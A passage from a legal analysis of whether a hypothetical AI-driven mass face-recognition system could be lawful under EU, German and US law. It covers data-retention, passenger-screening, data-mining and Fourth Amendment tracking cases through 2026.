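Governments argued that national security should be treated differently, and the judges addressed this in two rulings on the same day in 2020. In *Privacy International*, they rejected a British law that let ministers order telecoms companies to send everyone's traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies. In *La Quadrature du Net*, on French and Belgian laws, they allowed one exception to the ban on general retention, according to the court's press release *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International*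 (2020). A state may order companies to keep everyone's data if it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order may last only as long as strictly necessary, though the state can extend it if the threat persists. A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to check that the threat exists.

Under the French and Belgian laws, companies held the data until an authority asked for it, whereas the British agencies received everything. The test case is closer to the British system in this respect, because the state holds everyone's movement records from the start.

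*La Quadrature du Net* also allows a state to use software to search everyone's traffic and location data for signs of terrorism, provided there is the same kind of threat and review. The French law in that case did not let the software identify people at the first stage. To follow a particular person's data in real time, the authorities need a valid reason to suspect that person of involvement in terrorism and, except in an emergency, prior approval. In the test case, the state would follow everyone in real time without such a reason.

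Germany tried to comply by keeping the data for a shorter time. Its law required companies to store location data for four weeks and most other traffic data for ten weeks, with strict rules on who could see them. SCL's *Court of Justice confirms EU law prevents general and indiscriminate retention* reports that the court still found the law incompatible with EU law in *SpaceNet* (2022). The court treated keeping data and looking at them as separate interferences, each needing its own justification. According to the law firm Wiggin, this means that strict rules on access cannot make up for general retention. A government therefore could not justify keeping the test case's movement records just by promising that officers would need a judge's permission to open them.

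The Court of Justice was more lenient in a second case called *La Quadrature du Net*, in 2024. A French agency used IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to identify people who shared copyrighted works online. The judges allowed general retention of these addresses to fight any kind of crime, provided that companies keep them strictly separate from other data, so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a person's private life. An IP address may be the only way to identify someone who commits an offence online.

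A government could argue that a face, too, only indicates who someone is. That might help it defend a register of faces without times or places, but not a record of where each person had been.

Together, the rulings produce this ranking:

| Aim | Main measures the state may order |
|---|---|
| Protecting national security from a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable | General retention and automated analysis of traffic and location data, for a limited time and subject to review |
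| Fighting serious crime or preventing serious threats to public security | Retention of traffic and location data for particular groups or places, and orders to preserve data that companies already hold |
| Fighting crime in general | General retention of customers' identity data and, with strict separation, IP addresses |

### Screening every air passenger

*Ligue des droits humains* is the closest EU precedent for the test case, because it concerned software that looks for unknown suspects among a very large part of the population. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit. The data include names, itineraries, and contact, payment and luggage details. The unit's software compares them with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which are profiles based on past investigations and intelligence. According to Verfassungsblog (2023),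 the European Commission says these criteria help to find people involved in crime or terrorism whom the authorities do not yet know.

Belgium had extended the system to trains, buses and ships. The Ligue des droits humains, a human-rights group, challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's constitutional court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice. The Court described the system as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance and a serious interference with private life, but upheld the directive by interpreting it much more narrowly than its wording required.

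**Journeys.** The authorities may screen everyone who flies into or out of the EU. The judges reasoned that dangerous people could avoid the checks if the authorities left out some groups or regions. On flights between EU countries, the authorities may screen everyone only if there are solid grounds to believe that the country faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. This screening, too, must be temporary and open to review. Without such a threat, the country must limit screening to particular routes, travel patterns or airports and have evidence to justify the choice. The same limits apply even more strongly to travel by rail, road or sea.

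A government could apply the judges' point about avoidance to street cameras, since a plotter might also stay away from streets that have them. But the judges accepted that point only for flights across the EU's external border, where screening also speeds up border checks. They did not think it justified permanently screening everyone who travels within the EU, so it would hardly justify permanently screening everyone who walks down a street.

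The authorities may use the system only against terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel. Flying somewhere to prepare an attack would be one example. A similar condition would do little to limit the test case, because almost everyone who prepares a crime uses public streets.

The software may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have under alert. It may not search intelligence databases for patterns, since that could let the state build detailed profiles of people just because they intend to fly. In the test case, the state would build such profiles of people just because they leave home.

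**Self-learning AI.** The criteria must be "pre-determined", and the judges concluded that this rules out machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They added that AI's opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. An officer could then not check the result properly, and the person might not be able to challenge it in court.

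A designer could avoid the first objection by training a model once, having people test it and then freezing it. The second objection would still apply if nobody could explain the model's alerts. A legislator could also leave "pre-determined" out of a new law, but could not remove the Charter right to an effective legal remedy.

The judges also expected the criteria to reflect the authorities' experience of how offenders travel, but the designers of the test case have no past cases to draw on.

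**Human checks.** An officer in the passenger unit must review every match individually and may pass it on only if the officer reasonably suspects terrorism or serious crime. The unit must keep records of these reviews and have clear criteria for them. The police may not rely solely on the software's result to make a decision that seriously affects someone. That person must be able to understand how the software and its criteria work, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at first. If the case goes to court, the judge must see all the evidence, and so must the person unless this would threaten state security.

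In 2018 and 2019, officers rejected the software's result for at least five of every six people it had identified. The judges admitted that this limited the system's suitability, but did not consider it unsuitable, because it had already helped to identify dangerous passengers and officers could filter out mistakes. The digital-rights network EDRi argued in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) that such an error rate should have shown that the system was unsuitable.

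The sixth person was not necessarily a criminal either, since an officer had confirmed only that the match deserved further attention. In the test case, a far larger share of matches would probably be false, since even the very accurate detector imagined earlier would flag a thousand innocent people for each plotter.

The Court of Justice has set no maximum error rate. But its reasoning depended partly on the passenger system's past successes, and the test case has none.

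The passenger units may keep everyone's data for six months. They may keep a passenger's data for longer, up to five years in total, only if there is objective evidence that the passenger poses a risk. Police need new grounds to look up a passenger later, and they need approval from a court or independent authority except in an emergency. In a terrorism case, they may also obtain data on people they do not suspect if objective evidence suggests that the data would help.

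This part of the ruling probably helps the test case most, because the judges accepted temporarily storing data on millions of people who were not under suspicion. But a record of daily movements reveals far more than a record of a few flights a year, so a court might allow a much shorter storage period. Permanent storage would clearly exceed what this ruling allows.

Belgium also wanted its intelligence services to use the data for general monitoring. The judges did not allow this, because the directive lists the permitted purposes exhaustively. For the same reason, a state may not put the data into a single database that it also uses for other purposes. The risk of data being put to new uses is familiar from border control, where legislators have gradually given police and security agencies access to databases created for border checks and immigration (Kuskonmaz, 2026).

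National practice has taken time to change. In March 2025, almost three years after the ruling, the EU's data-protection authorities were still explaining how national laws must change (EDPB, *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment*, 2025).

### When police may collect biometric data

If the police ran the test case, they would also have to comply with the police data directive, Directive 2016/680. Besides strict necessity, its Article 10 requires appropriate safeguards and one of three grounds for processing biometric data:

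- a law authorises the processing
- the processing protects someone's vital interests
- the person has manifestly made the data public

A government might argue that preventing a pandemic protects vital interests, or that people who walk down a street make their faces public. The second argument is weak because people who show their faces in the street do not publish the templates that software makes from them. Whichever ground the government uses, the processing must be strictly necessary.

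The Court of Justice has explained strict necessity in several cases about people already suspected of a crime. The first, *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2023), usually called C-205/21, concerned a Bulgarian law that required police to take fingerprints, photographs and DNA from everyone formally accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. The judges held that police may not collect such data systematically without being required to check whether collecting it is strictly necessary and whether a less intrusive measure would work.

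In another Bulgarian case, C-118/22 (2024), a man convicted of giving false evidence wanted the police to remove his record, which contained biometric and genetic data. Bulgarian law allowed police to keep such records until the person died. The judges objected that the law did not require police to review periodically whether they still needed the data, and did not give the man a right to have it erased when it was no longer necessary.

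The court was more permissive in C-57/23 (2025), a case about a Czech deputy minister convicted of misconduct over a subsidy (MediaLaws, *Case C-57/23 (Policejní presidium)*). It held that a law may let police collect biometric data from anyone suspected of an intentional offence, provided it still limits them to what is strictly necessary. According to Eunews (2025), the law need not set a maximum storage period if it sets suitable deadlines for reviewing whether the data are still needed. A state could therefore store some people's data indefinitely, but only while the data remain necessary.

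The most recent ruling, *Comdribus*, concerned a climate activist whom French police had detained over an unauthorised demonstration. He identified himself but refused to be fingerprinted or photographed, according to eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics*. A court acquitted him of the original offence but fined him €300 for refusing. As the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-371/24* (2026) explains, the Court of Justice held that reasonable suspicion alone does not justify collecting biometric data. Police must give clear reasons in each case, though these can be brief, and the state may punish a refusal only if the collection was strictly necessary and the penalty is proportionate.

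This is a serious obstacle for the test case. If police cannot take one suspect's fingerprints without explaining why they need them, it is hard to see how they could collect everyone's templates without any suspicion. The judges warned against laws that lead to "indiscriminate and generalised collection of biometric data".

A government could object that these cases apply only to files the police intend to keep. The AI Act gives this objection some support, because its exceptions assume that scanning a crowd to find one dangerous person can sometimes be strictly necessary. The objection does not apply to the test case, which also involves keeping records.

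An intelligence service might avoid this directive, because it does not cover national security activities that fall outside EU law. That would be harder if the service relied on cameras owned by shops, stadiums or railway companies. In the passenger case, the judges held that airlines remain subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation even when the state orders them to hand over data for fighting crime.

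### Is an engineered pandemic a "foreseeable" threat?

If EU law applies, a government's best hope would be the exception for serious threats to national security. The government would have to argue that a pandemic started with an engineered pathogen is "foreseeable", even though it does not know who might start one or when.

The word "foreseeable" gives the government some support. The judges offered it as an alternative to "present", so it must cover threats at an earlier stage. Their ranking also gives more weight to more serious dangers, and few are as serious as an attack that could kill millions. They have set no limit on how often a state may extend an order.

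After the first *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, accepted that continuing threats such as terrorism and espionage justified general data retention, provided that the government regularly reviewed the need for it. The government renewed its order in the following years. According to Turmo's *National Security Concerns as an Exception to EU Standards on Data Protection*, the Conseil held that it must review the EU standards in light of France's own understanding of its security needs. A court that took this approach might also accept a continuing risk of engineered pandemics as a justification. However, Rojszczak's *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data* criticises the Conseil's position as a distortion and treats a genuine and specific threat as a condition for untargeted retention.

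The case law gives opponents a stronger argument. These rulings are the source of the requirement of concrete circumstances, which the Commission borrowed for the AI Act. The Court of Justice also distinguishes threats to national security from the "general and permanent risk" of serious crime. A government could reply that this distinction does not exclude permanent risks to national security. But the judges mention the specific nature of the circumstances as one of the differences, and a risk that someone might one day build a weapon has no specific circumstances.

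The time limit is also a problem, because the risk will last beyond six months or a year, as will the knowledge needed to engineer pathogens. If the government could keep renewing its order for that reason, the exception would become the rule.

Review would also achieve little. A judge can examine intelligence about a group or a missing sample, but a state relying on a general forecast would offer much the same grounds for renewal every year.

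Whether the exception applies may depend on what has actually happened. It would probably apply if a security service had reliable information that an unidentified group had obtained a dangerous pathogen and planned to release it. General warnings from scientists would probably not be enough.

The hardest case is between these two. Suppose someone publishes a tested method that a competent biology student could use to make a pandemic virus, but nobody is known to be using it. The publication is a concrete event, and the judges have said that a genuine or foreseeable terrorist threat can itself provide the required link between everyone's data and the state's aim. A court might therefore allow temporary measures while the government tightened controls on DNA suppliers and stockpiled protective equipment. It would be less likely to renew them once those safeguards were in place.

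Even then, the precedents would only let the government order companies to keep phone records, analyse them automatically or screen more flights. The Court of Justice has not extended the exception to identifying everyone in the street. The government would also have to explain why phone location data, which companies already hold, could not show most of the same movements without processing anyone's face.

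## Can a constitution forbid total surveillance outright?

Under the Charter and the Convention, a government can argue that a large enough threat justifies watching everyone. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has rejected part of that argument. It has held that the state may not record everything its citizens do, and it has ruled on an attempt to find unknown mass killers by screening millions of people.

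Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can strike down statutes, and people can bring complaints to it about laws that affect their rights. Most of its rulings on police databases rest on a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets people decide what others learn about their lives. The Court derives this right from the guarantees of human dignity and free development of personality in the Basic Law, Germany's constitution.

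### The search for sleepers

Some of the men behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 had lived in Germany. Police suspected that more "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they strike, were still there. All 16 German states searched for them by *Rasterfahndung*, or data screening, in which police obtain records from other bodies and use software to pick out people who fit a profile. The profile was a Muslim man aged 18 to 40 who was a current or former student and whose country of origin was on a list of mainly Muslim countries.

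Kant's *Nothing doing?*, which draws on a classified police evaluation, reports that the states collected data on about 8.3 million people, a tenth of the population. In North Rhine-Westphalia alone, registration offices, universities and the national register of foreigners supplied 5,233,721 records, according to the German text of the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling, *BVerfG 1 BvR 518/02* (2006). Of these, 11,004 matched the profile. Police later deleted more than a thousand of the matches, including some for women, because they did not meet the conditions of the court order.

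The federal criminal police, the BKA, pooled the states' results in a database of 31,988 records. It compared them with lists of people who might have the means to attack, such as pilots and users of flight simulators, and with data from nuclear power stations, chemical companies and biological laboratories. The comparison produced 101,314 apparent matches, of which officers confirmed 3,450 after checking them by hand. Police then examined 1,689 people individually. Kant notes that 825 of the 1,926 records marked as suspicious came from the Goethe Institutes, where many foreign students obtain the German certificate they need for university, so these students were in effect flagged for learning German.

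In North Rhine-Westphalia, police took further measures against eight people, none of which led to criminal proceedings. As far as the Court could tell, the screening exposed no sleepers anywhere in Germany. The BKA said that it had produced useful leads, and that the chance of catching even a few attackers justified the effort. But the BKA conceded in its own evaluation that the screening had not yet achieved its aim of finding more sleepers. There may have been none left to find, but the screening could not establish that.

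### General threats and concrete dangers

A Moroccan student in Duisburg challenged the order that had released his data. The state's police law allowed data screening only to avert a "present danger", and the lower courts had found one. They knew of no planned attack in Germany, but they pointed to threats of retaliation for the American strikes on Afghanistan and to 42 people in the state with suspected links to Osama bin Laden's network. They also reasoned that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be to count as a present danger. One appeal court held that even a remote possibility is enough if the harm would be exceptionally great.

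This is very close to Bostrom's argument from expected harm. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected it by six votes to two in its *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006). The judges agreed that a greater harm can lower the probability the state has to show, but they required courts to weigh how severely a measure intrudes on people and how likely it is to succeed. However terrible the harm, the state needs facts that make it sufficiently likely in the particular case. The judges called this a concrete danger (*konkrete Gefahr*, "specific danger" in the official translation).

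German law distinguishes several levels of danger. The table uses definitions from this ruling and from the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 2 March 2010* (2010), which concerned phone records. The examples are invented.

| Level | What the state must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General threat | Such attacks are possible | Scientists warn that someone could engineer a pandemic virus |
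| Impending danger | Facts that point to a type of attack, a foreseeable time and people whom police can at least partly identify | Members of an extremist group have tried to buy the virus's DNA |
| Concrete danger | Facts that make harm sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future | Someone has stolen a sample and written that he will release it |
| Present danger | Harm that has begun or will almost certainly occur very soon | He is on his way to a station with the sample |

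Data screening requires at least a concrete danger. The judges did not require the danger to be present already, because screening takes so long that it would then usually come too late. They also accepted that sleepers might pose a permanent danger, one where harm could occur at any point over a long period. But a permanent danger needs the same factual basis. A forecast that biotechnology will become cheaper and easier would not provide that basis, though a reliable informant's report that a trained attacker is living in Cologne under a false name might.

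The judges were strict partly because the police were looking for sleepers, who behave normally. Ordinary behaviour therefore became part of the profile, and nothing a person did could distinguish him from an attacker. The search also risked stigmatising Muslims. The killer in the test case would also be hard to identify, since he may do nothing unusual in public until the attack.

Justice Haas, who dissented, thought the intrusion was minor because the state already held most of the data and, in her view, people remain practically anonymous in a database of millions. She thought the number of people screened makes no difference, since each person's rights suffer only from what happens to that person. She also argued that security strengthens freedom, because people who fear for their lives are not free.

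Her strongest point was that a strict threshold makes screening useless against people who give no warning. The majority had no full answer, but held that the Basic Law does not allow the state to pursue absolute security, which means accepting that it may miss some attackers a broader search could have found.

The ruling does not forbid all mass screening, and the court did not strike down the police law itself. If investigators knew that an unidentified laboratory worker had stolen a pathogen and intended to release it, they could probably screen the records of every laboratory worker in the state, even though nearly all of them would be innocent.

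### The ban on total recording

The 2010 ruling concerned a law that made telecoms companies keep traffic and location data on all their customers for six months. The judges declared it void because its rules on data security, use and transparency were too weak, but held that such storage could be lawful in principle. They gave several reasons:

- Many separate companies held the data, and the state had no direct access to them.
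- Authorities could request data only for a specific reason.
- The companies did not store the content of messages or the websites people visited.
- They had to delete the data after six months, which was about the longest period the judges would accept.

In the test case, the state itself holds records of everyone's movements in one place, searches them constantly and keeps them permanently. Using private camera operators would not remove the problem, because the judges treated companies that store data on the state's orders as its agents. Using an intelligence service would not remove it either, because the judges applied the same conditions to intelligence services and acknowledged that this would often prevent them from using the data.

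The Federal Constitutional Court also held that the state must not keep a complete record of how citizens use their freedoms, and called this rule part of Germany's constitutional identity. A law that aimed to store as much data as possible in case it was useful to the police would be unconstitutional, however strictly it regulated the use of the data. Before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, by contrast, a government may be able to make up for the breadth of a system with better supervision.

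In an older English translation published by the German Law Archive (2024), the ruling requires legislators to consider the "totality of the various data pools already in existence" before adding another. Together, these collections must not make it possible to reconstruct virtually everything citizens do. German lawyers call this cumulative weighing an *Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*, an overall account of surveillance. This requirement may weaken a government's argument that the surveillance in the test case is not total because it does not operate in homes or record conversations.

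The order in which a state adopts surveillance measures therefore matters. A state that already stores phone locations has less room to add cameras that record where people go. The judges did not say how to add up such different intrusions or what total would breach the constitution, which weakens the idea. They also struck down the data retention law because its safeguards were inadequate, not because it recorded too much, so they did not settle where total recording begins. But a permanent record of everyone's movements in public, added to phone and passenger data, would cover most of what many people do outside their homes.

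### Scans that find nothing

Police in Bavaria secretly read the number plates of passing cars and compare them with lists of wanted vehicles and people. If a plate does not match, the system deletes it at once. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2008 that a scan without a match does not interfere with the driver's rights. It reversed this view in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), after a complaint by a man who regularly drove between his homes in Bavaria and Austria.

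The judges reasoned that police deliberately check every car, so the drivers who do not match are an intended part of the search. Each may drive on only because the database contains nothing against them. In a free society, people should be able to travel without the state arbitrarily recording their movements or making them prove they are law-abiding.

The British judges in *Bridges* considered the effect of a momentary face scan negligible. The German judges considered plate scanning a serious interference, partly because it can affect anyone, although deleting the data immediately makes it less serious. They added that a number plate is less personal than a face, so they would presumably judge face scanning more strictly.

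Police therefore need a reason for each scanning operation, and the list they search must fit that reason. Speculative checks at any time and place are incompatible with the rule of law. These limits would rule out the live matching in the test case even if the system kept no records. However, the Federal Constitutional Court had already ruled in 2008 that police may not scan plates without cause or across a whole area, and Verfassungsblog's *Zwischen modernem Sicherheitsrecht und klassischem Polizeirecht* (2019) concluded that the new view changed little in practice.

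Two parts of the 2018 ruling could help someone designing a narrower system. One allows the state to check people without specific grounds if they engage in dangerous activities, because they have a special responsibility to the public. The judges had drivers and regulated businesses in mind, but the argument applies at least as well to scientists who handle lethal viruses.

The judges also distinguished plate readers from speed cameras, which record a plate only after detecting an offence and so do not interfere with the rights of other drivers. They might treat software that detects suspicious behaviour like a speed camera if it identified people only after an alert and discarded the images of everyone else, since ordinary video already shows their faces. The comparison is weakened, however, because preparing a mass murder is far harder to define than speeding.

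### Software that searches police files

In an order on Germany's counter-terrorism database, the Federal Constitutional Court (2020) held that using data mining to avert danger requires at least a "sufficiently concretised" danger, a threshold close to the impending danger in the table. It developed this idea in February 2023 in case 1 BvR 1547/19, on police laws in Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse's police were using a platform from the American company Palantir to link their files and search them for connections.

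Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that automated analysis of police data interferes further with people's rights even if police collected all the data lawfully, because software can produce knowledge about people that no single file contains. For intrusive analysis, the state must show a sufficiently concretised danger to especially important interests, such as life. The legislature may set a lower threshold if it tightly limits the data and the methods. The judges were particularly wary of self-learning systems, because officials may be unable to trace how they reach their results. The court declared Hamburg's law void and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

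The AI in the test case would fail this standard, because it searches everyone's records to find out whether any danger exists. In July 2025 the civil-rights group GFF filed a constitutional complaint against the Bavarian police's use of Palantir's software.

German governments have also tried to let police search the internet for faces. In October 2024, after a fatal knife attack in Solingen, the Bundestag passed a law that would have allowed federal police to compare suspects' faces with publicly available images. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, blocked it. The coalition that took office in May 2025 revived the plan, along with AI analysis of police data, and the interior ministry drafted legislation that year.

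Unlike the test case, these powers would start from a particular person. But to find that person's face online, software may have to compare it with millions of other people's faces. Under the reasoning of the 2018 ruling, those people could argue that the search interferes with their rights too, so a German law would need to limit such searches to serious and specific grounds. The AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping would also stop police from using AI to build a general database of internet faces for these searches.

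### How far the German rule reaches

The German parliament could try to authorise total recording by amending the Basic Law, which would take two thirds of the votes in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. But Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect basic principles, including human dignity. The Court has linked constitutional identity to this article, so even a unanimous parliament probably could not authorise total recording. The German people could, however, adopt a new constitution under Article 146.

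Article 79(3) may still allow a good deal of surveillance short of total surveillance. In 1970 the Court upheld an amendment that permitted secret wiretapping, and in 2004 it upheld one that permitted the bugging of homes.

EU law would not provide an easy way around the rule. Germany's Constitutional Court normally leaves review of EU measures to the Court of Justice, as long as the EU protects fundamental rights about as well as the Basic Law does, but it makes an exception for constitutional identity. If an EU regulation required every member state to run the test case, the German court could declare it inapplicable in Germany. The Court of Justice would object that only it may invalidate EU law, and neither court can force the other to give way. This conflict might never arise, because the regulation would probably also breach the EU Charter.

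The German judges could not stop other countries from building such a system. The 2010 ruling obliges Germany to defend its constitutional identity in Europe, so German ministers would have to oppose the regulation, but a qualified majority could outvote them. France or Poland could also act alone, subject to their own constitutions and the European courts. But German authorities could not lawfully take part, so the system would miss more than 80 million people. A gap of that size might be tolerable for ordinary policing, but it is much more damaging to a plan that depends on catching every person who is preparing to cause mass death, since a pathogen released in Germany would not stop at the border.

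## When does tracking people in public count as a search under the Fourth Amendment?

In Germany, police interfere with a driver's rights when they check a number plate, even if the check finds nothing. American judges must first decide whether police carried out a search, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether face recognition counts as one.

For decades the U.S. Supreme Court held that people have little privacy on public roads, but since 2012 it has been much more suspicious of electronic tracking. Its latest ruling on tracking, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), concerns phone records. Lower courts already disagree about whether the reasoning in *Chatrie* extends to networks of cameras.

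### From a telephone booth to phone records

Courts originally found a search only when officials physically intruded on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that FBI agents had conducted a search when they recorded a gambler's calls with a microphone attached to the outside of a public telephone booth, even though no agent had entered the booth. Courts have since also asked whether officials violated a reasonable expectation of privacy.

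Under *Katz*, the Amendment also does not protect what people knowingly expose to the public, which makes camera surveillance easier to defend. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), a case about voice samples, the Supreme Court remarked that nobody can reasonably expect that "his face will be a mystery to the world".

The Supreme Court applied the same idea to travel in *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Police had hidden a radio beeper in a container of chemicals and used its signal to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have seen the car on the road. When the defendant warned that police would then be free to watch any citizen around the clock, the Court replied that "different constitutional principles" might apply if police ever used such dragnet methods. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, it held that using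 a beeper to learn what is inside a private home is a search.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police used a thermal imager from outside a house to detect heat. The Supreme Court held that this was also a search, even though the device revealed nothing intimate. The justices wanted to preserve the degree of privacy from government that people had when the Amendment took effect, whatever technology the police acquired later.

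The Supreme Court began to limit tracking in public in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. The majority held that this was a search because the officers had physically interfered with the car. Five justices, in two separate opinions, also thought that tracking someone for so long breaches a reasonable expectation of privacy, even on public roads. Police rarely had the staff to follow anyone for weeks, so people could assume that they weren't being tracked for that long.

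That view became law in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained records of which phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to. The justices held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". Phone companies kept such records on everyone, so police could pick a suspect and then look up his past movements.

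Chief Justice Roberts described *Carpenter* as narrow and wrote that it did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras. A government defending the test case would quote that sentence. But Roberts did not discuss cameras that recognise faces, and a network that identifies everyone who walks past may not count as a conventional tool.

### The robbery in Midlothian

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police could not identify him, but security footage showed him apparently talking on a phone, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant for data from Google. Such a warrant orders a company to hand over data on every phone that was in a certain area at a certain time. Google's Location History service recorded its users' positions about every two minutes, and more than 500 million people had switched it on.

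The data came in three stages:

1. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery.
2. Officers narrowed the list to nine people, and Google showed where they had gone over two hours, including outside the circle. The data included trips to homes, a school and a hospital.
3. Officers chose three of the nine, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

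Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the data. On appeal, the judges of the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit split seven to seven on whether there had been a search. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that there had been. Justice Kagan wrote the opinion, and Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson joined it.

Kagan found Location History even more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*. It typically logged a phone's position 720 times a day, compared with 101 times for Carpenter's phone. It was accurate to about 20 metres, whereas the phone mast records placed Carpenter within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. It could also estimate which floor of a building a phone was on. Users consulted and edited it as a private journal of where they had been.

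The government mainly argued that two hours of data reveal too little to count as a search. *Carpenter* had left open whether police could obtain less than seven days of records without conducting a search. Kagan rejected any exemption for short periods, because even a single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can be private, and police could use short requests to see who attended a gun show or a political rally. She also pointed out that the Amendment's protection has never depended on how much officials find. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the recordings in *Katz* lasted 18 minutes. An exemption would also be hard to define. If the limit were six hours, she asked, could an officer request the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then make another request starting at 12:30?

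The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, under which the Fourth Amendment does not protect information that people voluntarily give to someone else. The doctrine comes from two 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. The justices had refused to apply it in *Carpenter* because location records are far more revealing and people do not really choose to share them. The government argued that Location History was different because users had to switch it on, and only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kagan was not persuaded, because Google had repeatedly prompted people to opt in and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without the service, while the prompt did not explain how often it would record their location. She added that almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires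 some kind of opt-in.

The passage most relevant to the test case explains why even a short request to a huge database is dangerous. The database already covers all of a phone user's movements, "in both public and private places", so police can choose exactly the hours they want. This gives the government "a virtual panopticon with which to scrutinize its citizens' activities". The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which unseen guards could watch every prisoner. Bostrom used the same word for his system of freedom tags. According to Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, this may be the word's first appearance in a Supreme Court majority opinion.

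The justices left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable. Chatrie may gain nothing from his victory, because courts usually admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a warrant. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) nevertheless describes the ruling as important for the police, since many other apps still collect people's locations.

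### How the other justices might vote on cameras

Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but he would abandon the *Katz* test, which he thinks has no basis in the Amendment's text and leaves too much to judges' intuition. He would instead ask whether the government searched a person's "papers" or "effects". Chatrie could view, edit, export and delete his location data, and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorised access. Gorsuch therefore considered the data Chatrie's property, even though Google stored it, much as a car still belongs to its owner after a valet takes the keys.

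This theory offers people little protection in the test case. Police camera recordings belong to the state, and the people recorded cannot edit or delete them. Opponents could argue that measuring someone's face is a search of the "person", which the Amendment also protects, but Gorsuch did not discuss that argument, so they could not count on his vote.

Justice Alito, dissenting, argued that courts did not treat an order to hand over documents as a search until the late nineteenth century, and that Chatrie had given Google his data voluntarily. He also thought the case much weaker than *Carpenter*, because the data covered only two hours and the geofence was centred on a public place. He warned that warrants might soon be necessary for "all forms of digital surveillance". A Just Security article describes this prediction as overblown and the decision as modest. Opponents of camera networks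 might prefer Alito's reading of the decision, since it would give them a broader precedent.

Justice Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but saw no search here, because the data showed Chatrie's movements in public and he had chosen to share them with Google. The movements in the test case are also public, but nobody voluntarily discloses them to a company.

The test case could therefore produce a different majority from the one in *Chatrie*, because opponents of permanent records might win over a dissenter even if they lost Gorsuch. A permanent record of everyone's movements resembles the tracking in *Jones* and *Carpenter* more than a request for two hours of data does. Barrett does not object to *Carpenter*. Alito dissented in that case, but he had earlier written one of the opinions in *Jones* that treated long-term GPS tracking as a search.

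### Phones go indoors, street cameras do not

Much of Kagan's reasoning applies to a network of face-recognition cameras. The network in the test case keeps a searchable record of everyone, so the state has already tracked anyone who later becomes a suspect. Officers could pick out any two hours from that record. People also have less choice about being tracked than Google's users had, because they can leave a phone at home but can't easily hide their faces in public.

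The main difference is that people carry phones into private places. Kagan's panopticon passage mentions private places, and she distinguished *Knotts* partly because the police there had followed a car only on public roads, a fact she called "crucial" to that decision. The test case has no cameras in homes, so a government could argue that *Knotts* still applies.

One answer to the argument from *Knotts* is that *Jones* also concerned a car on public roads. Kagan noted that the *Carpenter* majority had endorsed the view of the five justices in *Jones* "even though the movements occurred in public". *Knotts* therefore cannot exempt all public tracking from the Fourth Amendment regardless of how long it lasts.

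Opponents could also point out that street cameras reveal visits to private places. A camera opposite an abortion clinic records who goes in, and most of the private trips on Kagan's list end at a door visible from the street. This argument is weaker, because the police in *Knotts* followed the car to a private cabin, and the justices did not object to their learning that it had arrived there.

### A city seen from the air

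The closest appeal ruling is *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), decided by the full Fourth Circuit. In 2020 Baltimore's police hired a company to fly planes with powerful cameras over the city for at least 40 hours a week. The cameras took a picture every second and covered about 90% of the city on a typical day. People and cars appeared only as dots, but analysts could follow a dot to and from a crime scene. The company kept the images for 45 days. Community activists sued to stop the programme.

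The judges held, by eight votes to seven, that police carried out a search when they accessed this record. The planes did not fly at night, so analysts could not follow the same dot from one day to the next. But the majority thought police could still identify people, for instance by noticing where a dot started its day or by comparing its route with footage from ground cameras. The dissenters thought the record too fragmentary to reveal the whole of anyone's movements.

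The Baltimore planes filmed people only outdoors, so under the ruling, tracking can count as a search without reaching into homes. The system in the test case would also be more intrusive than the planes, because it names people immediately, works at night and keeps its records permanently. A federal court in the Fourth Circuit's five states would therefore probably find a search when police looked up someone's past movements. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow the Baltimore ruling.

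### One camera outside one house

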